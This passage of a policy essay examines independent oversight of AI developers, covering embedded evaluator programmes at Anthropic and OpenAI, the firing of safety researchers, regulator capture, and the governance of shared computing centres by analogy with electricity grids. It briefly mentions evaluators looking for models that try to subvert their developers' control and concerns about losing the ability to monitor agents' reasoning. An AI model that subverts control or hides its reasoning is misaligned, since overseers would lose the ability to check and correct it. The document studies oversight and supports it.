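| To whom do they take serious concerns? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government | The operator's head, then the sponsor, and a government body if outsiders are in danger |

The case for continuous assessment is that monitoring systems and models change constantly, so a finding from March may be out of date by June. Where a company can't yet host evaluators continuously, the paper accepts repeated visits of flexible length as a temporary measure. The company should give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason. This rule would also help an overseer at a range, because a pattern of weak reasons for refusing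 is worth reporting.

Quarterly reports should include the evidence, the main uncertainties and any earlier recommendations that the company hasn't carried out. The company may redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators should say whether a redaction matters to their conclusions. One test is whether the company would want the same kind of detail removed from a flattering report. The company should then publish its plan for responding and report on its progress.

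The paper mentions exit clauses as a way to ease companies' fear of legal trouble. Such clauses could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out. They would undermine these recommendations, because a developer would be most likely to withdraw when the findings were bad. If a sponsor had to offer an exit clause to persuade developers to take part, the overseer should at least be free to publish who withdrew and when.

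### What Anthropic and OpenAI had granted by December 2026

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, though it wanted to approve reports by firms it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

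Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly to the redactions.

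Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic has divided access into three levels, and METR is at the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of a risk report, is at the lowest and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review. These levels let a company build trust gradually, but they also give an evaluator at the lowest level a reason to avoid a harsh first report.

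For METR's November report, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. This was a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered only narrow categories. An overseer should therefore check that the terms of each assessment match the general promise.

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations with separate tasks:

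- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control.
- Transluce is spending six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
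- Goodfire is analysing models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers.

These tasks are useful, but Apollo has narrower access than an employee. It may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and may talk only to staff OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it would make the company look bad.

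Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, but the logs neither confirm this nor rule it out. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell the public only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company control over some of the most useful evidence. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes its right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

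Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the programme did not provide the promised employee-like access, which is correct on the published terms. By December, Anthropic had come close to its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had brought in more evaluators but given them less access.

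### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them said OpenAI had objected to their contacts with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

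Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, and that the IT department had failed to remove the access she once had for her work.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its public statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, referred to a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter but did not describe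 the breach. METR declined to comment.

The public evidence can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its findings and the only accounts of the researchers' conversations are their own. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but an employee who reads that a colleague lost his job over contacts with METR may say less to METR, whatever the real reason was. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR. It did not withdraw, and METR was among the four organisations it chose in November.

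A sponsor can prevent some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on what the operator's staff may tell the overseer. At the invented range, the contract could let all engineers discuss the logs, settings and faults with the overseer in private, but bar them from passing on A's source code. The operator would have to give the sponsor written reasons before dismissing an engineer over contact with the overseer. The sponsor could then judge whether the engineer had leaked a secret or reported a fault.

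### Capture and rotation

An overseer that works beside an operator for years learns the facility well, but it may also start to see problems the way the operator does. This is called capture, and it can happen without bribery. An inspector who relies on the same people for explanations every day may find it hard to write that they were careless. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, which increases this risk.

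Banks offer a comparison because US regulators station examiners inside the largest ones. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cites these examiners as a model for embedded evaluators but admits that the parallel is imperfect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too readily to banks. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. Though only one anecdote, this suggests that changing inspectors every few years may not be enough to prevent capture.

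There is stronger evidence that the choice of inspector affects the findings. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Since both groups inspected the same banks, differences between banks can't explain the gap. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry. Concern for the local economy and a lack of resources explained some of the difference. Alternating inspectors made the problem visible, but a rule about examiners' future jobs would have left much of it in place.

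Limits on later employment still remove one reason for leniency. US law bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised, and it sets a similar limit for senior auditors who want a top financial job at a client. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods for its assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests such periods mainly to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a developer's competitors. A sponsor that wants honest reports also needs to stop the overseer's staff from joining the operator.

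Rotation limits how long an inspector can work with the same people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally moves its resident inspectors at nuclear power plants after at most seven years. AI has few organisations to rotate, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. That would protect secrets, but it would further reduce the supply of evaluators and make each one more dependent on the developer it works with.

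Secrecy can also weaken checks within an evaluator. METR's embedded team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This makes a leak less likely, but fewer colleagues could notice if the team became too lenient.

The sponsor of the invented range could alternate between two outside engineers each quarter, at the same total cost as employing one. If one objected to 10% of the discarded runs and the other to 2%, the gap might only reflect differences between the runs they reviewed. To check, the sponsor could give both engineers the same 50 runs, without telling either what the other decided, and see whether the gap remained.

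### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Section 10(d) of Illinois' SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with section 10. Section 10(a)(5) also requires these developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Because the developer hires the auditor, it can choose who audits it, as the industrial plants in Gujarat could.

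California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Two other California bills, as introduced in 2025, dealt with outside auditors, but neither required developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

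Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, although the AI Act behind it is binding law. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with some exceptions. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary, promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its November programme as part of keeping that promise.

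None of these texts specifies who should operate a test facility. The EU code comes closest because it covers who conducts the tests, but an external evaluator could satisfy that wording while using a facility run by a developer or its contractor. The rules also leave the details of oversight open. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

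An auditor could confirm that developer A had its model tested at an outside range, as its published safety plan promised, without asking how the operator chose which runs to discard. The sponsor has to write the overseer's powers into the operating contract and make every developer accept them before submitting a model. Otherwise, the operator could promise A to keep records secret and then be unable to show them to the overseer.

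## Operating shared computing facilities

Users of a shared computing centre produce their own results, so an operator with a conflict of interest has less opportunity to distort them than it would at a test range. But the operator runs the queue, which determines how soon users can do their work. It also applies the prices and employs engineers who may be able to read the models and data on the machines. Letting the builder run the centre is less risky than letting it run a test range, as long as it doesn't compete with the other users. The most likely builders, however, sell chips, cloud services or AI models, and each of these businesses could gain from controlling the queue.

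### What the builder could gain

A chip company that operates a shared computing facility could favour projects that use its programming tools, because it wants users to write software that runs best on its own chips. A cloud company gains from a long queue, because some users will give up and rent computers from it instead. Suppose a university needs 100,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), and the public machine charges $1 per chip-hour while the cloud company charges $3. If the wait drives the university to the cloud, it pays an extra $200,000.

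A company that develops AI models gains if a rival's work starts late. It can also learn about the rival from the queue's records without opening any of the rival's files. If the records list a job that used 4,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the job took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. That total is a good clue to the size of the rival's next model, and the job's end date is a clue to when that model might be released.

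### The electricity grid as a precedent

The closest precedent is the electricity grid. Traditional American utilities owned both power stations and the high-voltage lines that carried their output. Independent power stations could reach distant customers only over those lines, so a utility could protect its own stations by refusing independent ones capacity on the lines or giving them worse service.

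In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between US states, found that utilities had been discriminating in this way. In Order 888, FERC let them keep both businesses but made them separate the two internally, which it called functional unbundling. A utility had to publish its terms for using the lines and accept the same terms for its own wholesale power sales. It also had to quote separate prices for power and transmission, and get its information about the lines from the same electronic network its customers used. Under a companion rule, Order 889, a utility's sales staff could not get better information than outsiders.

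These rules helped new sellers enter the market. FERC's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999) reports that power traders' sales rose from 1.8 million megawatt-hours in the first quarter of 1995 to more than 400 million in the same quarter of 1999, although a significant part of this was the same electricity being resold.

Even so, by 1999 FERC doubted that internal separation was a lasting solution. The same company still owned both departments and earned more if its rivals' power didn't get through. Customers complained that utilities understated the spare capacity on their lines, treated them unfairly when lines were overloaded, and ran information sites that were hard to use. FERC often couldn't tell afterwards whether a utility had favoured its own plants or applied a sound engineering rule.

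FERC also suspected that many cases were never reported. Customers feared retribution from the company whose lines they needed, complaints were slow and expensive, and a ruling couldn't restore a sale that a trader had already lost. Similarly, a scientist who needs more machine time at a computing centre next year may not want to accuse the operator of favouritism, so a sponsor shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the queue is fair.

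### Independent operators and market monitors

In December 1999, FERC's Order 2000 encouraged utilities to hand control of their power lines to regional transmission organisations, a type of independent system operator, which is a body that runs lines other companies own. FERC left the decision to the utilities and stressed in a later white paper that they did not have to sell their lines to make operation independent.

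FERC had proposed three conditions for the operator's independence. The operator, its staff and its outside directors could have no financial interest in companies that traded on the grid. No such company, or group of similar companies, could control the operator's decisions. And only the operator could propose changes to the terms for using the lines. The final rule let a market participant hold an active stake of up to 5% in the operator, with a limit of 15% for each class of participant, but required the participant to sell the stake within five years, according to FindLaw's *Rules Spurring Formation of Regional Transmission Organizations*.

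An operator's independence also depends on who sits on its committees. FERC rejected the first governance plans for the New England and New York grid operators because utilities would have had too many votes on the committees that advised the operators' boards. At a computing centre, the equivalent is the panel that ranks applications for machine time. A chip company with no share in the operator could still protect its interests if its staff and research partners filled that panel.

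Each US regional grid operator has a market monitor that looks for manipulation and for improper decisions by the operator. Western Resource Advocates (2024), an environmental group, lists internal monitors in California and at the Southwest Power Pool, while Texas and the Midwest use an outside firm, Potomac Economics. An internal monitor knows the systems better but works for the organisation it watches. In Order 719, FERC (2008) removed monitors from the direct supervision of the operator's managers and required operators to give them data, staff and money. Western Resource Advocates recommends having both an internal and an external monitor for at least the first three years of a new market. A new computing centre could do the same, with an analyst who knows the queue software and an outsider who checks the analyst's work.

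### The three European models

Since 2009, European Union law has given member states three main ways to separate grids from power generation. The last column shows how each would apply to a machine that a chip company has built.

| Model | Who owns the lines | Who operates them | At a computing centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership unbundling | A company that no power producer or seller controls | The same company | The chip company sells the machine to an unconnected operator |
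| Independent system operator | The power group | An unconnected company | The chip company keeps the machine, and someone else runs the queue |
| Independent transmission operator | A subsidiary of the power group | The same subsidiary, under strict rules | A subsidiary of the chip company runs the queue under supervision |

The third model disrupts the owner least and is the hardest to police. The subsidiary must have its own staff and assets, and a compliance officer who reports to the regulator. Its managers must wait four years after leaving before working elsewhere in the group. But the group still receives the subsidiary's profits, so the incentive that worried FERC remains.

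Under the second model, the operator plans new investment but the owner normally has to pay for it, which can lead to disputes. The operator of a computing centre might want more storage so that small users can keep their data on site, while the chip company, as owner, might prefer to spend the money on more chips. Ownership unbundling avoids this dispute, but a builder that sells the machine no longer has a reason to make it cheap to run.

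### Whether separation worked

The effect of separation is hard to measure because most places changed their market rules at the same time. In a 2022 study of US power plants, the economist Steve Cicala estimated that organised markets cut production costs by about $3 billion a year, largely by shifting output to cheaper plants. This is good evidence that scheduling many plants together under common rules lowers costs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the operator's independence.

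A single operator for a region can also be more competent than many separate ones. FERC's order cites a Wisconsin power supplier's account of a 1997 incident in which a line between two regions overloaded. Operators in Wisconsin learned of the problem only when the line shut itself off, and the surrounding system nearly blacked out. Computing centres gain less from joint operation, because an overloaded machine at one centre doesn't overload machines at another.

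Independent operators took years to negotiate, and plans for one in the Pacific Northwest and Rocky Mountains collapsed after more than two years. Utilities there and elsewhere worried that some of them would face higher charges, lose rights under existing contracts, or have to share revenue. Functional unbundling also took effort, because utilities had to follow detailed rules of conduct and FERC had to enforce them.

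The old owners may also keep a great deal of influence after an operator becomes formally independent. *Replacing the Utility Transmission Syndicate's Control* (2024) argues that the governance of regional operators has not changed since they began and now holds the industry back for the benefit of established companies. A computing sponsor should therefore review its allocation panel whenever new kinds of user arrive, because the panel's original members may protect the interests of the earliest users.

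The comparison with electricity is limited because a power station usually can't build its own grid, while a user who dislikes a public computing centre may be able to rent chips elsewhere. Favouritism in the queue does the most harm to the users public facilities exist to serve, those who can't afford to rent chips.

### Who runs the public AI facilities

Public AI facilities divide these roles in very different ways. Some buy or borrow time on other organisations' machines and never own a computer.

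| Facility | Owner or main funder | Builder | Operator | Who allocates time | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Many public and private providers | Varies | Each provider; a university centre runs the shared services | A programme led by the National Science Foundation | Companies contribute time |
| European AI factory (JUPITER, Germany) | EuroHPC, with German funding | Eviden and ParTec | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | European and German bodies | None known |
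| Planned European AI gigafactory | Winning consortium | Consortium | Consortium's hosting entity | Consortium, with a guaranteed public share | Whatever the public doesn't buy |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | UK government | HPE, with Nvidia chips | University of Bristol | UK public research bodies | None known |
| AMD machines at Oak Ridge | US Energy Department and companies | AMD and partners | Hosted at the national laboratory | Shared between department and companies | A share of unclear size |

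The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024. Its private partners included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026), and the National Science Foundation puts their number at more than 25. In September 2026 the foundation chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is worth $35 million over five years, and the centre will build a single portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

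Neither university centre sells chips or AI models, so this operator has fewer conflicts than any of its large corporate partners would. But the Texas centre also runs machines that the portal's users will need, and it could gain if the portal steered people towards them. The operator also has limited power over its suppliers. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that the award doesn't pay for buying infrastructure, so the centre depends on machines that others provide. A company that can decide each year how much computing time to give has influence over the programme even without a vote.

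In October 2025, the Energy Department announced a partnership with AMD at Oak Ridge. The companies would supply machines and capital, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. Such a deal can bring a machine into service sooner than a government purchase, but the value of the public's share depends on which hours it covers.

### Gigafactories and the public's share

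The planned European gigafactories go furthest in combining building with operation. EuroHPC JU, the European body that buys and shares supercomputers, plans to support up to seven of them (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Each will have the equivalent of at least 75,000 or 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips when complete, while JUPITER has the equivalent of about 24,000. The winning consortia will finance, build and run the facilities, which may cost €4–5 billion or more each, and public bodies will sign long contracts for part of the machine time.

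The EU's contribution can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Member states must at least match it, so if they contribute no more than that, public money will equal at most 34% of the cost. The consortium can sell the remaining computing time. Large cloud companies can be major customers and keep control over how they run the capacity they rent.

EuroHPC will have public jobs share the schedule with commercial ones. If a public user needs a very large block of chips, for example to train a large model, the consortium only has to provide it on a "best-efforts basis". A public user could therefore receive every hour it had paid for and still be unable to run its most important job.

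Each gigafactory will have a Public Governance Body, which must approve major changes of ownership and some agreements with foreign users. It will also monitor which types of user get access. These duties don't include checking the order of the queue, so the service agreement in each contract would need to limit waiting times and give someone the records needed to enforce those limits.

The tender has much stricter rules on nationality than on competition for machine time. EU interests must control the company that leads each consortium, and qualified staff working in the EU must run the critical systems. The European AI Forum (2026), which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, asked for safeguards on who could join the consortia, emphasizing technological sovereignty. But a European cloud company would gain from delaying its rivals' jobs just as an American one would.

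No gigafactory has an operator yet. In November 2026, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium-sized facilities to February 4, 2027, to give member states more time to commit money. It kept the December 3, 2026 deadline for the large ones.

Transferring a machine to a third party can also damage trust. The National Science Foundation decided to transfer a Wyoming supercomputer, which the National Center for Atmospheric Research uses for weather and climate research, to a new operator it did not name. Carlos Martinez of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected in YubaNet that scientists had no chance to comment and that the timeline and selection process were unclear. The new operator may be excellent, but users can't check its conflicts of interest until they know who it is.

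### An invented machine with a 40% reservation

In a hypothetical example, a company that makes chips and AI models builds a 10,000-chip machine for a public sponsor and also operates it. The contract gives the company 40% of each day's machine time, at hours the company chooses, and leaves 60% for outside users.

The machine supplies 240,000 chip-hours a day. For 12 hours during the day, outside users have more work than it can handle. At night they have enough for only 6,000 chips, because much of their work needs someone present to start jobs and correct mistakes.

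| | Company limited to 4,000 chips every hour | Company has priority by day |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chips, day | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Outside users' chips, day | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Company's chips, night | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Outside users' chips, night | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Idle chips, night | 0 | 3,000 |
| Company's share of the day | 40% | 40% |
| Outside users' share of the day | 60% | 45% |

The company keeps to its contract in both cases. With daytime priority, it leaves 3,000 chips free by day and 9,000 by night, an average of 6,000, or 60% of the machine. But outside users can't fill the extra night-time capacity, so they use only 45%.

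Interruptions make this slightly worse. Each morning the company takes back 3,000 chips on which outside jobs are running. If those jobs save their work every two hours, each loses an hour's work on average. That wastes 3,000 chip-hours a day and reduces the outside users' share to about 44%. A user who needs 4,000 chips for two days without a break can't run the job, because only 3,000 are free during the day.

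A monthly report would show that the company used 40% and made 60% available. An hourly record of each party's chips would reveal the daytime priority, but the sponsor needs the queue software's log to find the interruptions and long waits. The log should record who submitted each job, how many chips it requested, when it joined the queue, when it started and stopped, and why.

Applying the 40% limit to every hour would solve the problem, but it would stop the company from running any job on more than 4,000 chips. The sponsor could instead let the company book a larger block a week ahead if it gave back the same number of daytime hours later that month.

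The company could also list 500 working chips as under repair and run its own jobs on them, which would give it another 5% of the machine. This resembles the complaint that utilities understated the spare capacity on their lines. The sponsor could check the repair log against the power meters, because a broken chip shouldn't draw full power for hours.

Charging everyone the same price would still favor the company if it kept the fees. At $2 per chip-hour, its own researchers' payments would come back to it, so it could outbid outside users at little real cost. To prevent this, the sponsor could collect the fees itself or cap the company's hours regardless of how much it was willing to pay.

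US grid rules offer a model for handling the company's reserved share when the company isn't using it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a company that builds a line to connect its power station can claim priority on the line's spare capacity if it has specific plans, with milestones, to use it for future plants. For the first five years, FERC presumes that such plans exist unless someone shows otherwise. The sponsor could likewise protect the company's 40% for a fixed period, then ask for evidence that it needs the chips. In the meantime, any idle reserved chips would go to the next outside user in the queue.

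A neutral operator would have no reason to hide chips or delay rivals, but it would still have to honour the company's contractual right to choose its hours. The sponsor therefore has to correct the allocation rule as well as replace the company.

### Keeping models and data secret

An operator's administrators can usually read anything in a machine's memory or storage. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and prevents even the administrators from reading it. The user first requests a signed report from the chip listing the software it is running, checks the signature against the manufacturer's key, and sends a model only if the report is correct.

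Using an enclave shifts trust from the operator to the chip's manufacturer, which is little help if the manufacturer is also the operator. Researchers have broken several enclave designs, especially with physical access to the machine. An enclave also doesn't hide how many chips a job uses or for how long, and it doesn't stop the operator from delaying the job.

Separating the staff protects some of what the enclave leaves exposed. The people who run the queue would work in their own offices, use their own accounts and have no duties in the company's sales or research teams. FERC's experience with Order 889 suggests that the separation needs constant checking, because an engineer can pass on a rival's plans in a conversation that leaves no record.

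An outside evaluator has further reasons to avoid a developer's own cloud. If it tests developer A's model on A's computers, A's administrators might be able to copy the questions and train the next model on them. They could also see which dangers the evaluator was investigating, or switch to a more cautious version of the model once they recognised a test. The evaluator might never find evidence of this, so its report would be less convincing even if A had done none of these things. Developers B and C would object even more strongly to sending their unreleased models to A's cloud.

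Developer A, for its part, reasonably fears that someone may steal its model if the model leaves its computers. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk in outside evaluation, including model theft, stolen passwords and access that continues after a test ends. They treat access to computing infrastructure as one of six types of access, each with its own risks. Their suggested precautions include giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a set date.

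A neutral computing centre with enclaves could protect both the developer and the evaluator. The developer would send an encrypted model, the evaluator would send encrypted tests, and the enclave would release only what both had agreed to. Deciding what to release is the hard part. A bare score protects the developer best, but an evaluator who can't read the transcripts may not notice that a model failed because of a broken tool. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety, calls for secure access for independent third parties (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), so providing it is still partly a research problem.

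### Data centres that rival states could both trust

The problem is most severe if two rival states agree to limit how they train AI models. Each would want proof that the other was keeping to the agreement, but neither would hand over its models. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would later check the snapshots against the developer's record of the training run.

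One way to check such a record is to repeat a randomly chosen part of the training and see whether it produces the same result. This requires a computer that can read the model and the data. If one of the two states built or ran this computer, the other would fear theft. A neutral country could run the building, but both states might still suspect the supplier of hiding something in the chips.

The two states could reduce this suspicion by inspecting a random sample of the machines. Suppose X supplies 20 identical machines and has secretly altered 2 of them. If Y picks 10 at random and takes them apart, it has a 76% chance of including at least one altered machine. If X has altered only one, the chance falls to 50%. Y's engineers would also have to recognise the alteration, which is doubtful in a chip with billions of parts. Both states might prefer older, simpler chips from ordinary shops,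 since a supplier would have had less reason to tamper with them.

The two states could operate the facility jointly. Starting a check could require a key from each, and either could stop it alone if it saw data leaving the building. The facility would output only whether the results matched, and both teams would then watch the storage being destroyed. To keep a state from stopping every check it finds inconvenient, the agreement could count a second stoppage as a failed inspection.

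Results may not match exactly even if both states are honest, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips. The states would have to agree on a margin wide enough to avoid accusations over harmless rounding errors but too narrow for a state to hide forbidden training. They could set it by first running models that both already had, with engineers from each side at the same machines.
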